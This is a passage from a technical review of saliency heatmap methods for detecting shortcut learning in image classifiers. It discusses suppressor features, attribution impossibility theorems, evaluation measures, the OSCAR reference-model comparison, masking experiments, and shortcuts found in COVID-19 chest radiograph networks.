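But Pattern doesn't show which features the model uses. Any classifier with the same outputs would get the same values, whichever features it used. If every waterbird in a dataset were on water, Pattern would mark the background even for a network that used only the bird. Pattern shouldn't replace heatmaps in a search for shortcuts, because a shortcut has to be both associated with the label and used by the model.

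One can check whether the highlighted feature is associated with the label without using a heatmap. In the example of the white and grey birds, one could compare the brightness of the backgrounds in the two classes. If it is the same, the highlighted background may be a suppressor. Signed heatmaps allow a similar check, since x₂ contributes zero on average in both classes, while x₁ contributes an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Absolute values would hide this difference.

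### Benchmarks with hidden shapes

For a benchmark with known answers, Clark, Wilming and Haufe hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in noisy pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. There were four tasks:

- The class determines which shape appears, always in the same place, and the shape is added to the background.
- The task is the same, but the shape is multiplied with the background.
- The class determines the shape, which can appear anywhere and in four orientations.
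- Both shapes appear in every picture, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Each task came with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels beside a shape carry information about the noise underneath it and act as suppressors. This made 12 datasets of 40,000 pictures each. The researchers applied 16 heatmap methods to networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. One measure was the share of each map's total that fell on the shapes.

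The heatmaps were usually worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With movable shapes on smoothed noise, the two networks reached 99.5% and 100% accuracy, yet a simple edge detector that doesn't use the networks at all did better than nearly all the heatmap methods.

Clark and colleagues blame the suppressors for the worse maps in smoothed noise, but fainter shapes could also have contributed. They adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background, and the movable shapes had a weight of 0.375 in smoothed noise and 0.575 in independent noise. The fourth task allows a fairer comparison because the weight was 0.1 with both backgrounds.

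The scoring also uses the second reading. It counts any credit assigned to the background as an error, even if the network uses the background to remove noise, so a perfectly faithful map could get a low score.

The fourth task reveals a problem with the statistical association property. Each shape is bright in half of the pictures in each class and dark in the other half, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Taken literally, the property would rule out highlighting the shapes, although they alone determine the class. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as important and say that this agrees with the definition, but it agrees only if one considers the pixels together.

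### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a more realistic shortcut, a translucent watermark added to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

The first kind of network learned the shortcut. Its AUROC, the probability of giving a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 on images with the same mix of watermarks but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version had an AUROC of 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

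The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. When an image had a watermark, the average pixel in the watermarked area received about twice the importance of the average pixel in the whole image, whichever version the network had learned from. In images without a watermark, this ratio was about 1. Depending on the heatmap method, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%.

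Another experiment suggests that this happens partly because of how pixels are encoded as numbers. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but several methods now gave the bright watermark less importance instead of more. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a pixel with the value 0 gets zero importance, however the network uses it.

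The researchers conclude that heatmaps mostly reflect conspicuous features of the test image, and suggest that this may also explain why maps highlighted the copyright tag in the horse photographs. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues had also erased the tag and seen the classifier's answers change, and this evidence does not depend on a heatmap. Their deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag, so being conspicuous was not enough for the tag to be highlighted in every map.

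The figure of 2% to 3% may understate the difference among watermarked images, because it apparently also covers images without watermarks, which had a ratio near 1 in every case. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.85 on the 80/20 images and 0.90 on clean ones, so some of the importance assigned to the watermark in their maps may be correct. The study shows that the maps can't identify a shortcut, but it doesn't show how badly they misrepresent the watermark's influence, because Clark and colleagues didn't report how much adding the watermark to a picture changed each network's output.

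They obtained a similar result for overall brightness, an attribute that has no location in the image. Networks trained to distinguish animals from vehicles learned to use the brightness of the photograph, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five heatmap methods assigned brightness an importance that depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

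### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose a reader accepts that a map describes only the model and wants to know what would happen if a highlighted feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that many maps don't provide this information. Their main result applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the values for all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.
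- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. When a method has these two properties and the class of possible models is fairly rich, we cannot conclude, without strong assumptions about the data or the training, that a reader of the map does better than random guessing. This applies both to predicting how the model would respond to a change and to deciding whether a feature is spurious.

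A model with one feature shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare three functions:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x² | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Completeness requires the method to give the feature a value of 1 in every row, so a reader can't tell from that value whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. Because of linearity, the same can happen to any feature in a model that sums many such functions. A rich class of models contains all of them, so the reader can't rule any out.

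Running the model on changed inputs avoids this limitation, because the theorem concerns only what one can infer from the map. Entering 1.5 shows the model's output at 1.5, and replacing the background behind a bird shows how the score for that picture changes. Repeating the replacement on many pictures gives its average effect. These tests don't reveal the effects of changes nobody tried, and an unnatural edit may produce an unnatural response.

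The theorem doesn't cover some maps, such as raw gradients, which don't have to add up to any particular total. In the table, raw gradients would give the right direction for a very small change from 1, though not necessarily for a large one. The theorem also doesn't mean that every map is uninformative. When Serianni and colleagues varied only the correlation in the Waterbirds training data, the maps changed as expected. The mathematics alone can't justify trusting a method, but experiments like this can justify trusting it on similar networks.

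*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Credit for a feature that lowers the score

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study a case in which a heatmap and a direct test can disagree. They add a red marker to all pictures of dogs and some pictures of cats, so that the marker becomes evidence for "dog". On a picture of a cat, the marker can then lower the score for "cat" without changing the classifier's prediction.

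Suppose the score for "cat" is 0 for an empty picture, 2 for the marker alone, 5 for the cat alone and 4 for both. Adding the marker raises the score by 2 when the cat is absent and lowers it by 1 when the cat is present, so the marker's Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0.5. Erasing the marker from the picture with both raises the score from 4 to 5, but a reader who saw the positive Shapley value would think that the marker supports "cat".

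Nagarajan and colleagues propose another rule from game theory, the least core. It divides the total so that no set of features receives much less than the score it achieves on its own. They prove that, under certain conditions, the least core gives less credit to features like the marker, and their experiments support this. But with only two features, as in this example, it also gives the marker 0.5.

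This problem differs from suppression because the marker is associated with a label. In both cases, though, a feature can get positive credit for reasons a reader wouldn't guess, and erasing the feature is a more direct way to find out what it does in a given picture.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a widely used check on heatmap methods, which replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. Guided backpropagation had this problem in their later study of birds and dogs.

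Passing the test proves much less. Suppose the weights in x₁ − x₂ change at random from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and 0.9. For x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the contributions change from 4 and −3 to 0.8 and 2.7. The method passes because its values changed, even though it assigned the suppressor a nonzero value before the change. Haufe and colleagues class the test as a measure of faithfulness, a type of measure they criticise for ignoring how the features relate to the label in the data. A method may also pass and still fail to reveal a network's errors on chest radiographs.

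There are other reasons not to rank methods by this test. A method that returned new random noise for each set of weights would do very well, because its maps would change completely. A failure can also partly depend on the picture. If a white digit is on a black background, a method that multiplies by pixel values will leave the background empty whatever the weights are, so the maps will look alike before and after the weights change. The test is most useful for rejecting a method whose maps stay the same on varied pictures.

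### When a correct map gets a bad score

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that people may reject a map because it correctly shows what the network relies on. If every radiograph with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom, a network may learn to look for the cross. A map that highlights the cross is then correct, but a user who expects to see the tumour may call it a bad map.

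To avoid relying on such expectations, Domeniconi and colleagues made a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Backgrounds came from the same distribution for all six classes, so they could not help predict the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers treated the shape as the correct heatmap.

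This rules out a background shortcut, but a network could still use the background as a suppressor. The empty shapes are also a problem, because a network has to use the pixels inside the outline to tell an empty square from a filled one. In an empty square, those pixels show only background. If the correct map includes just the outline, it leaves out pixels the network needs.

Domeniconi and colleagues used this dataset to test measures that don't require a correct map. One of them, Average Drop, multiplies the picture by the map and records how much confidence the network loses. A useless map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well as real maps, presumably because the network could still recognise the dimmed picture. They propose a combined measure, ARCC:

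$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method is applied again to the masked picture. Complexity is the fraction of the picture that the map highlights. ROAD compares the effect of removing the least important pixels with that of removing the most important ones. ARCC matched the known shapes better than the other measures, and on FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset, it did about as well as ROAD alone.

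But ARCC can penalise a correct map of a shortcut. If coherency and ROAD are both 0.9, a map of a tag that covers 2% of the picture scores 0.93, while a map of a background that covers 80% scores only 0.42. If the network uses the whole background, the second map scores low because it accurately highlights a large area. This problem would not show up on the shape dataset, because its backgrounds never predict the class.

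### Better than a blob in the middle

A heatmap method can also score well on real photographs for reasons unrelated to the network. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a method that always highlights the centre will often highlight the object. Scoring better than a map of random noise is therefore too easy a standard.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test for a network that detects AI-generated photographs in product reviews. The test compares each heatmap with three trivial controls that ignore the detector: random noise, a centred blob and an edge map of the picture. A heatmap passes only if removing what it highlights changes the detector's score more than removing what the best control highlights, and the difference is statistically significant.

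The researchers' main published counts use the easier comparison with random noise, so they don't show how many maps would pass the stricter rule. Of 17 maps, 12 beat random noise on edited photographs and 8 on fully generated images. The 17 seem to include the blob and the edge map, neither of which beat random noise. Methods that cover or alter parts of the picture did best, while no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. The researchers' own preferred map located the edited area only about as well as the centred blob.

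Kuturin and colleagues regard their rule as necessary but not sufficient. A map that beats the controls has passed only one kind of deletion test, and one that fails may do better with more pictures. The result also depends on the detector. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its heatmaps did better than random noise. If an edit hardly changes a detector's output, even a perfect heatmap method will find little in the edited area.

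## Five datasets, three models each: separating shortcut regions from task regions

Comparing a heatmap with a centred blob or an edge map can show that it is no better than a trivial one, but not what it would look like if the model did not rely on the shortcut. A reference model, trained on data where the shortcut doesn't help, comes closer to showing this. Serianni and colleagues had no reference model when they compared lipstick and gender maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a method called OSCAR. In 2026, Achara and colleagues extended OSCAR from whole datasets to single images.

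Both versions compare three models of the same design:

- The audited model predicts the label. It may have learned a shortcut from unbalanced training data.
- The reference model predicts the same label, but its training groups are roughly equal in size.
- The attribute model learns from the same balanced images to predict the spurious attribute, such as gender.

If the audited model relies on gender, its heatmaps should resemble the attribute model's in ways that the reference model's heatmaps don't explain.

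### From three heatmaps to two scores

The 2026 version computes two scores for each image:

1. Divide the image into R cells, average the heatmap within each cell, and rank the cells by importance. This gives a ranking u for the audited model, v for the attribute model and w for the reference model.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts u from w, and another that predicts v from w. Keep the errors of these predictions, the residuals r_u|w and r_v|w.
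3. Correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is the shortcut alignment: $\rho_{\text{sc}} = \text{corr}(r_{u|w},\ r_{v|w})$
4. Swap the roles of v and w to get the task alignment, which measures what the audited and reference maps share once the attribute map is accounted for: $\rho_{\text{task}} = \text{corr}(r_{u|v},\ r_{w|v})$

These are partial correlations. The shortcut alignment can also be computed from the three ordinary correlations:

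$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \frac{\rho_{uv} - \rho_{uw}\,\rho_{vw}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{uw}^2)(1-\rho_{vw}^2)}}$$

OSCAR applies the same formula to the cells' median ranks over all test images, so it gives one score for the whole dataset. Because it uses ranks, the overall brightness of a heatmap has no effect. But ranks exaggerate small differences between cells that hardly matter.

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of brain scans, subtracted the reference ranking from the other two and correlated the differences. Since both differences contain the same reference ranking, even three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5, a problem that partial correlation avoids. The study's six correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.85, and only three were significant in a test that allowed for the shared ranking.

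### An example with four cells

Suppose the label is blond hair, the attribute is gender, and a portrait has only four cells. In this example 4 means most important. (The papers give the most important cell rank 1, but reversing all the rankings doesn't change the scores.)

| Cell | Audited | Attribute | Reference | Audited, residual | Attribute, residual | Share of shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
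| Hair | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 1% |
| Forehead | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 3% |
| Jaw | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 72% |
| Neck | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 24% |

The ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute rankings is only 0.20. The audited ranking has a correlation of 0.4 with the reference ranking, and the attribute ranking has one of −0.8, so the shortcut alignment is

$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \frac{0.2 - 0.4 \times (-0.8)}{\sqrt{(1-0.16)(1-0.64)}} = 0.95$$

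To find out which cells are responsible, Achara and colleagues standardise both sets of residuals and multiply them cell by cell. The products c_i add up to the score:

$$\rho_{\text{sc}} = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i$$

The jaw contributes most because both models rank it higher than the reference ranking predicts. The neck contributes 24%, even though the audited model ranks it last, because both models rank it lower than predicted and the product of two negative residuals is positive.

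The task alignment is also 0.95, so a high shortcut alignment doesn't mean that the audited model ignores the task. The neck provides 63% of the task alignment and the hair only 9%, even though the reference model ranks the hair first. The audited model therefore doesn't necessarily use every cell that is bright in these contribution maps. Achara and colleagues give the same warning in the 2026 study, where they found that the recognisable shapes in their real maps came mainly from cells that both models ranked higher than predicted.

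High scores are also easy to get by chance with four cells. Of the 24 possible attribute rankings, two can't be scored because they match or exactly reverse the reference ranking, and six of the other 22 give a shortcut alignment of at least 0.8. Chance matters less in the real maps, which have between 64 and 3,136 cells, but neighbouring cells are not independent, especially with Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

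This affects OSCAR's significance test, which shuffles the cells 10,000 times and compares the real correlation with the shuffled ones. Shuffling breaks up the smooth patches in a heatmap, so two unrelated smooth maps could look significantly correlated.

### Does the score follow the training data?

A more convincing test is to change how strongly the attribute predicts the label. For OSCAR, Achara and colleagues trained an audited model on 10,000 CelebA portraits that included only 25 blond men and 25 women without blond hair. With a ResNet-50, the shortcut alignment was 0.96. They did the same with chest radiographs from CheXpert, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute, and the score was 0.91.

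They then added more images that went against the correlation, up to 40% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose and the shortcut alignment fell, to near zero for the radiographs and below zero for the portraits. The ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute maps was less sensitive to the change, so including the reference model improves the measure's sensitivity.

The experiment also shows that a model can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased CelebA model with an AUROC of 0.982, and from those of a model trained on balanced groups with an AUROC of 0.972. Yet the two models had very different worst-group accuracies.

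### The five datasets

Achara and colleagues (2026) deliberately built biased training sets from five image collections. They divided the images that went against the correlation equally between two groups, so the CelebA set, for example, had 500 blond men and 500 women without blond hair. The test sets had equal numbers from all four groups. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, for the audited model and then the reference model.

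| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training images against the correlation | Gap, vision transformer | Gap, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 1,000 of 10,000 | 24 → 7 | 28 → 5 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 1,000 of 10,000 | 37 → 10 | 41 → 12 |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 200 of 10,000 | 42 → 6 | 24 → 3 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital | 1,000 of 30,000 | 32 → 11 | 40 → 28 |
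| ISIC2019 | Melanoma or mole | Source of the photograph | 1,000 of 5,000 | 38 → 14 | 25 → 11 |

Balanced training reduced the gap every time, but the ResNet reference model for Camelyon17 still had a gap of 28 points, so it may also rely on the hospital's staining or scanner. If it does, accounting for its map removes part of the shortcut from the comparison and makes the measured shortcut alignment too low.

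The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, with a variant for the transformers. For each image, Achara and colleagues kept only the positive contributions and joined the shortcut map and the task map into one long list of numbers. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find eight recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups:

$$V \approx WH$$

Each row of V is one image, each row of H is a pattern, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each image. An image can therefore contain several patterns, whereas Spectral Relevance Analysis puts each heatmap in a single cluster.

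In CelebA, the task maps were brightest on the hair and the shortcut maps were brightest lower in the picture. In CheXpert, the task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps highlighted the shadow of the breasts and other areas outside the lungs. In Waterbirds, the task maps were brightest in the middle, where the bird usually is, and the shortcut maps were spread over the background. The maps for Camelyon17 were mostly diffuse, and in ISIC2019 the two kinds of map sometimes overlapped. One would expect diffuse or overlapping maps if the shortcut is a tint or a camera's resolution, because neither has a particular location.

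Comparing the maps with outlines of the birds and lungs supports these descriptions for one transformer per dataset. The bird covers 13% of the average Waterbirds image but 58% of the brightest tenth of the task map. The lungs cover 24% of the average image and 39% of the brightest tenth. The lung result ranged from 27% to 55% between patterns, so some task maps did hardly better than an evenly bright map would. At most a tenth of the brightest cells in the shortcut maps fell on the bird or the lungs.

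Some patterns were associated with many errors. For one CelebA pattern, the transformer misclassified nine of the ten images that showed it most strongly. Nine of the ten people pictured were men, and eight were blond. These are extreme examples, because Achara and colleagues displayed the two patterns with the highest error rates in each case.

### Finding the riskiest images

If the patterns are useful, they should help an auditor find errors in new images. Achara and colleagues split each test set in half, calculated the error rate of each pattern in one half, and used these rates to rank the images in the other half by risk. They then counted how many of the errors in the second half were in the 20% of images ranked riskiest. A random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the errors.

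The table compares this ranking with three simpler ones. Each entry gives the percentage of errors found for the transformer and then for the ResNet.

| Dataset | Patterns | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment | Patterns in the audited map alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5 / 59.3 | 64.8 / 63.5 | 36.5 / 35.0 | 33.7 / 57.4 |
| CheXpert | 57.1 / 40.2 | 60.8 / 43.0 | 27.8 / 25.1 | 32.6 / 30.3 |
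| Waterbirds | 48.1 / 73.8 | 46.2 / 79.5 | 29.8 / 36.7 | 29.2 / 69.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4 / 46.2 | 55.3 / 53.6 | 17.1 / 19.7 | 21.6 / 34.5 |
| ISIC2019 | 40.2 / 31.5 | 44.2 / 34.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 | 24.6 / 26.1 |

The patterns do better than chance in all ten cases. The CelebA transformer misclassifies about 13% of all test images, but about 41% of the riskiest fifth.

But the task alignment does even better in nine of the ten cases, and it is a single number that needs no patterns or known errors. The shortcut alignment does much worse, and for Camelyon17 and ISIC2019 it is about as good as guessing. The errors are therefore easier to find by looking for images where the audited map differs from the reference map than for images where it resembles the attribute map.

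This may be because each heatmap explains the class that its own model predicted. If the audited model predicts "not blond" and the reference model predicts "blond", their heatmaps are likely to differ. Since the reference model does better on the difficult groups, many of these disagreements will be errors by the audited model. An auditor could find them by comparing the two predictions, without heatmaps. Achara and colleagues don't include this comparison among their baselines, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps add.

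The images ranked riskiest also changed considerably between training runs. When Achara and colleagues retrained all three models, between 26% and 53% of the images in the riskiest fifth from one run were also in the riskiest fifth from the other. Two random selections of a fifth of the images would overlap by 20% on average.

### Covering the highlighted cells

Achara and colleagues tested whether the audited models used the highlighted regions by dividing each image into 256 cells and covering 32 of them, or 12.5%. They covered the cells with the highest shortcut contributions, those with the highest task contributions, or a random selection. The shortcut mask left out the cells with the highest task contributions, and the task mask left out those with the highest shortcut contributions.

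The table shows how the gap between the best and worst groups changed, in points, when the masks came from the patterns. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Dataset and model | Gap without masks | Shortcut cells covered | Task cells covered | Random cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| CelebA, transformer | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert, ResNet | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
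| CheXpert, transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Waterbirds, transformer | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| ISIC2019, transformer | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Covering the task cells usually hurt performance a lot, especially in CelebA and Waterbirds, so those cells contain information the models need. The evidence that the models relied on the shortcut cells is much weaker. If they did, covering those cells should have narrowed the gap, but this happened in only three of the ten cases.

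Two of those three aren't convincing either. For the CheXpert ResNet, random masks narrowed the gap by almost as much. For the ISIC2019 transformer, covering the task cells narrowed it slightly more. In the remaining case, the CheXpert transformer, the gap widened by 3.2 points when the masks came from each image's own map instead of the patterns.

A model may still rely on the shortcut even if covering part of the image doesn't narrow the gap. In Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the image leaves plenty of lake or forest visible. In Camelyon17, the tint is everywhere, and the covered cells may have contained tissue needed for the task, which would explain why the gap widened.

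Masks can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to what they hide, an effect called missingness bias. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches for this reason. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a ResNet quickly changed its answers even when the least relevant regions were removed first. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows a similar effect in medical images, where covering unimportant regions pushed the prediction towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

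The 2026 shortcut study shows a clear sign of the same problem. When Achara and colleagues used a coarser grid, random masks and masks on the task cells each lowered the accuracy of the Camelyon17 ResNet by about 6 points. With a finer grid, random masks lowered it by about 24 points, compared with 6 for masks on the task cells. Many small holes seem to have disturbed the model more than losing the regions it was supposed to need.

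Transformers can avoid this problem by leaving some patches out altogether. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classified an image correctly after the covered patches were dropped, while a ResNet-50 misclassified the masked image. The cells in the masking experiment were 14 pixels wide and the transformer's patches were 16, so Achara and colleagues could not have dropped exactly the covered cells.

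### Changing the features inside the model

Another way to avoid covered patches is to leave the picture alone and change the model's internal features. Achara and colleagues multiply the features at each location i by a factor

$$\gamma_i = (1 - \Gamma_{\text{sc},i})(1 + \Gamma_{\text{task},i})$$

Γ_sc comes from the shortcut map after removing what it shares with the task map, and Γ_task comes from the task map in the same way. Both range from 0 to 1. A location that belongs only to the shortcut gets a factor of 0, and one that belongs only to the task gets a factor of up to 2.

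With the maps from the patterns, this narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and slightly raised overall accuracy. Maps averaged over the whole dataset were usually less effective, which suggests the patterns capture real differences between images. The CheXpert transformer improved most, with its gap falling from 36.9 to about 24 points. The reference model's gap was 10 points, so most of the difference between the two models remained.

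Much of the benefit for some datasets came from strengthening the task regions. Suppressing the shortcut regions alone did not reliably narrow the gap for Camelyon17 or ISIC2019. Repeating the suppression with newly computed maps had mixed results. After five rounds, the gap for the CheXpert transformer was 20.3 points narrower than at the start, but the gap for the CheXpert ResNet was 6.2 points wider.

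As a control, Achara and colleagues shuffled the shortcut maps before using them to suppress features, and this had little effect or made results worse. They did not report a similar control for the combined method. A centred blob would be a good control, because strengthening features at the centre might be enough to improve results on Waterbirds and on Camelyon17, where the label refers only to the centre of each image. They chose which layers to change by comparing results on the same five datasets, so the improvements may be smaller on new data.

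OSCAR had produced a much larger improvement in one case. Achara and colleagues used a single map for all the CelebA portraits to reweight the features of a ResNet-50, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they rearranged the values in the map, worst-group accuracy averaged only 21.1%, so the location of the values mattered. The gain was smaller for InceptionV3, where the correct map raised worst-group accuracy from 17.2% to 38.0% and the rearranged maps raised it to 27.1% on average. On the chest radiographs, the method gained 4 points for one network and lost 1 for the other.

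The difference may be due to alignment. CelebA's faces are all in roughly the same position, so one map can separate hair from jaw in every portrait, while fluid around the lungs can appear in different places. The authors also used the group labels of three quarters of the test images to set the strength of the reweighting, and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter.

### What the comparison requires

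Both methods work only for an attribute that someone already suspects and has labelled. They also need enough images from the rare groups to train the reference model, and these can be hard to find even in a large collection. For CelebA, Achara and colleagues could find only 1,374 blond men to train the reference model, compared with 2,500 people in each of the other groups. With brain scans, they couldn't make the reference model's training set fully balanced or the same size as the biased one.

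Someone who has all this may not need to repair the audited model. The reference model had a smaller gap in every case in these experiments, so it would often be better to use that model instead. The comparison makes more sense for an outside auditor who has to explain the faults of a model already in use, provided the attribute appears in a specific part of the image.

When nobody knows which attribute to suspect, Achara and colleagues suggest using other methods to propose candidate attributes and then testing them one at a time. Each candidate would need its own labels, balanced training set, reference model and attribute model.

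## Chest radiographs at a new hospital: whether heatmaps reveal wrong predictions

A hospital that buys a network trained elsewhere usually has no particular spurious attribute in mind and no reference model to compare the network with. But it can display a heatmap beside each prediction and hope that a radiologist will notice when the network has used the wrong part of the image. Chest radiographs are a good test case because researchers have found real shortcuts in them and several hospitals have published large collections.

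### Text markers and image edges

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs. To find out what such networks had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They took 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital's collection. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

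The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish radiographs also did much worse on the other dataset, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

The heatmaps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of one. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side).

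DeGrave and colleagues then edited some images to test these suspicions. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative radiograph. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Judging by the published p-values, only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually are in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

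They also trained a generative network to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs and often the markers and edges of the image too. The altered images typically fooled the classifiers, DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). This test can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs, because both often changed at once. The exchange of markers is therefore better evidence, although it covers few images.

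The heatmaps were useful here because they gave DeGrave and colleagues something to test. But the differences in markers and edges were also visible when the researchers averaged all the radiographs from each source.

Some shortcuts in these collections have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can distinguish positive from negative radiographs, the shortcut is available in the data. In COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset, both sharpness and contrast predicted the label.

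Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body at both the original and new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will seem to generalise.

### Correcting the maps

If a heatmap falls outside the lungs, an obvious remedy is to train the network until it falls inside them. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of doing this with masks of the relevant region. They expected the heatmaps and the accuracy on new data to improve together.

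In one task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from a Spanish collection and 10% from an American one, and in the test these proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the other task, the network had to recognise pneumonia, and the spurious attribute was the direction of the X-rays. The association was again 90% in training and reversed in the test. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

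The table shows results for ordinary training and three of the alternatives. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap is the intersection over union of the mask and the brightest part of an input-gradient map.

| Training method | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
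| Penalise differences between the internal features of the shuffled and original images | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise gradients outside the mask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For enlarged hearts, two of the three alternatives improved both the maps and the accuracy. The third was the most accurate, but its maps were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For pneumonia, the network with the best maps did no better than guessing, and the most accurate network's maps overlapped the boxes less than the ordinary network's did.

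The direction of the X-rays probably explains part of this. It changes how the whole chest looks, so a network can use it while relying only on pixels inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a shortcut inside the mask.

They also made an artificial dataset in which the shortcut was a small box in the corner of each picture. On this dataset, better maps did tend to go with better accuracy. But one network was trained only on pictures in which the box was shuffled into noise, so it could not have learned the shortcut. It classified new pictures well, yet its maps still highlighted the box. Normal models had produced the same kind of false alarm with planted hospital tags.

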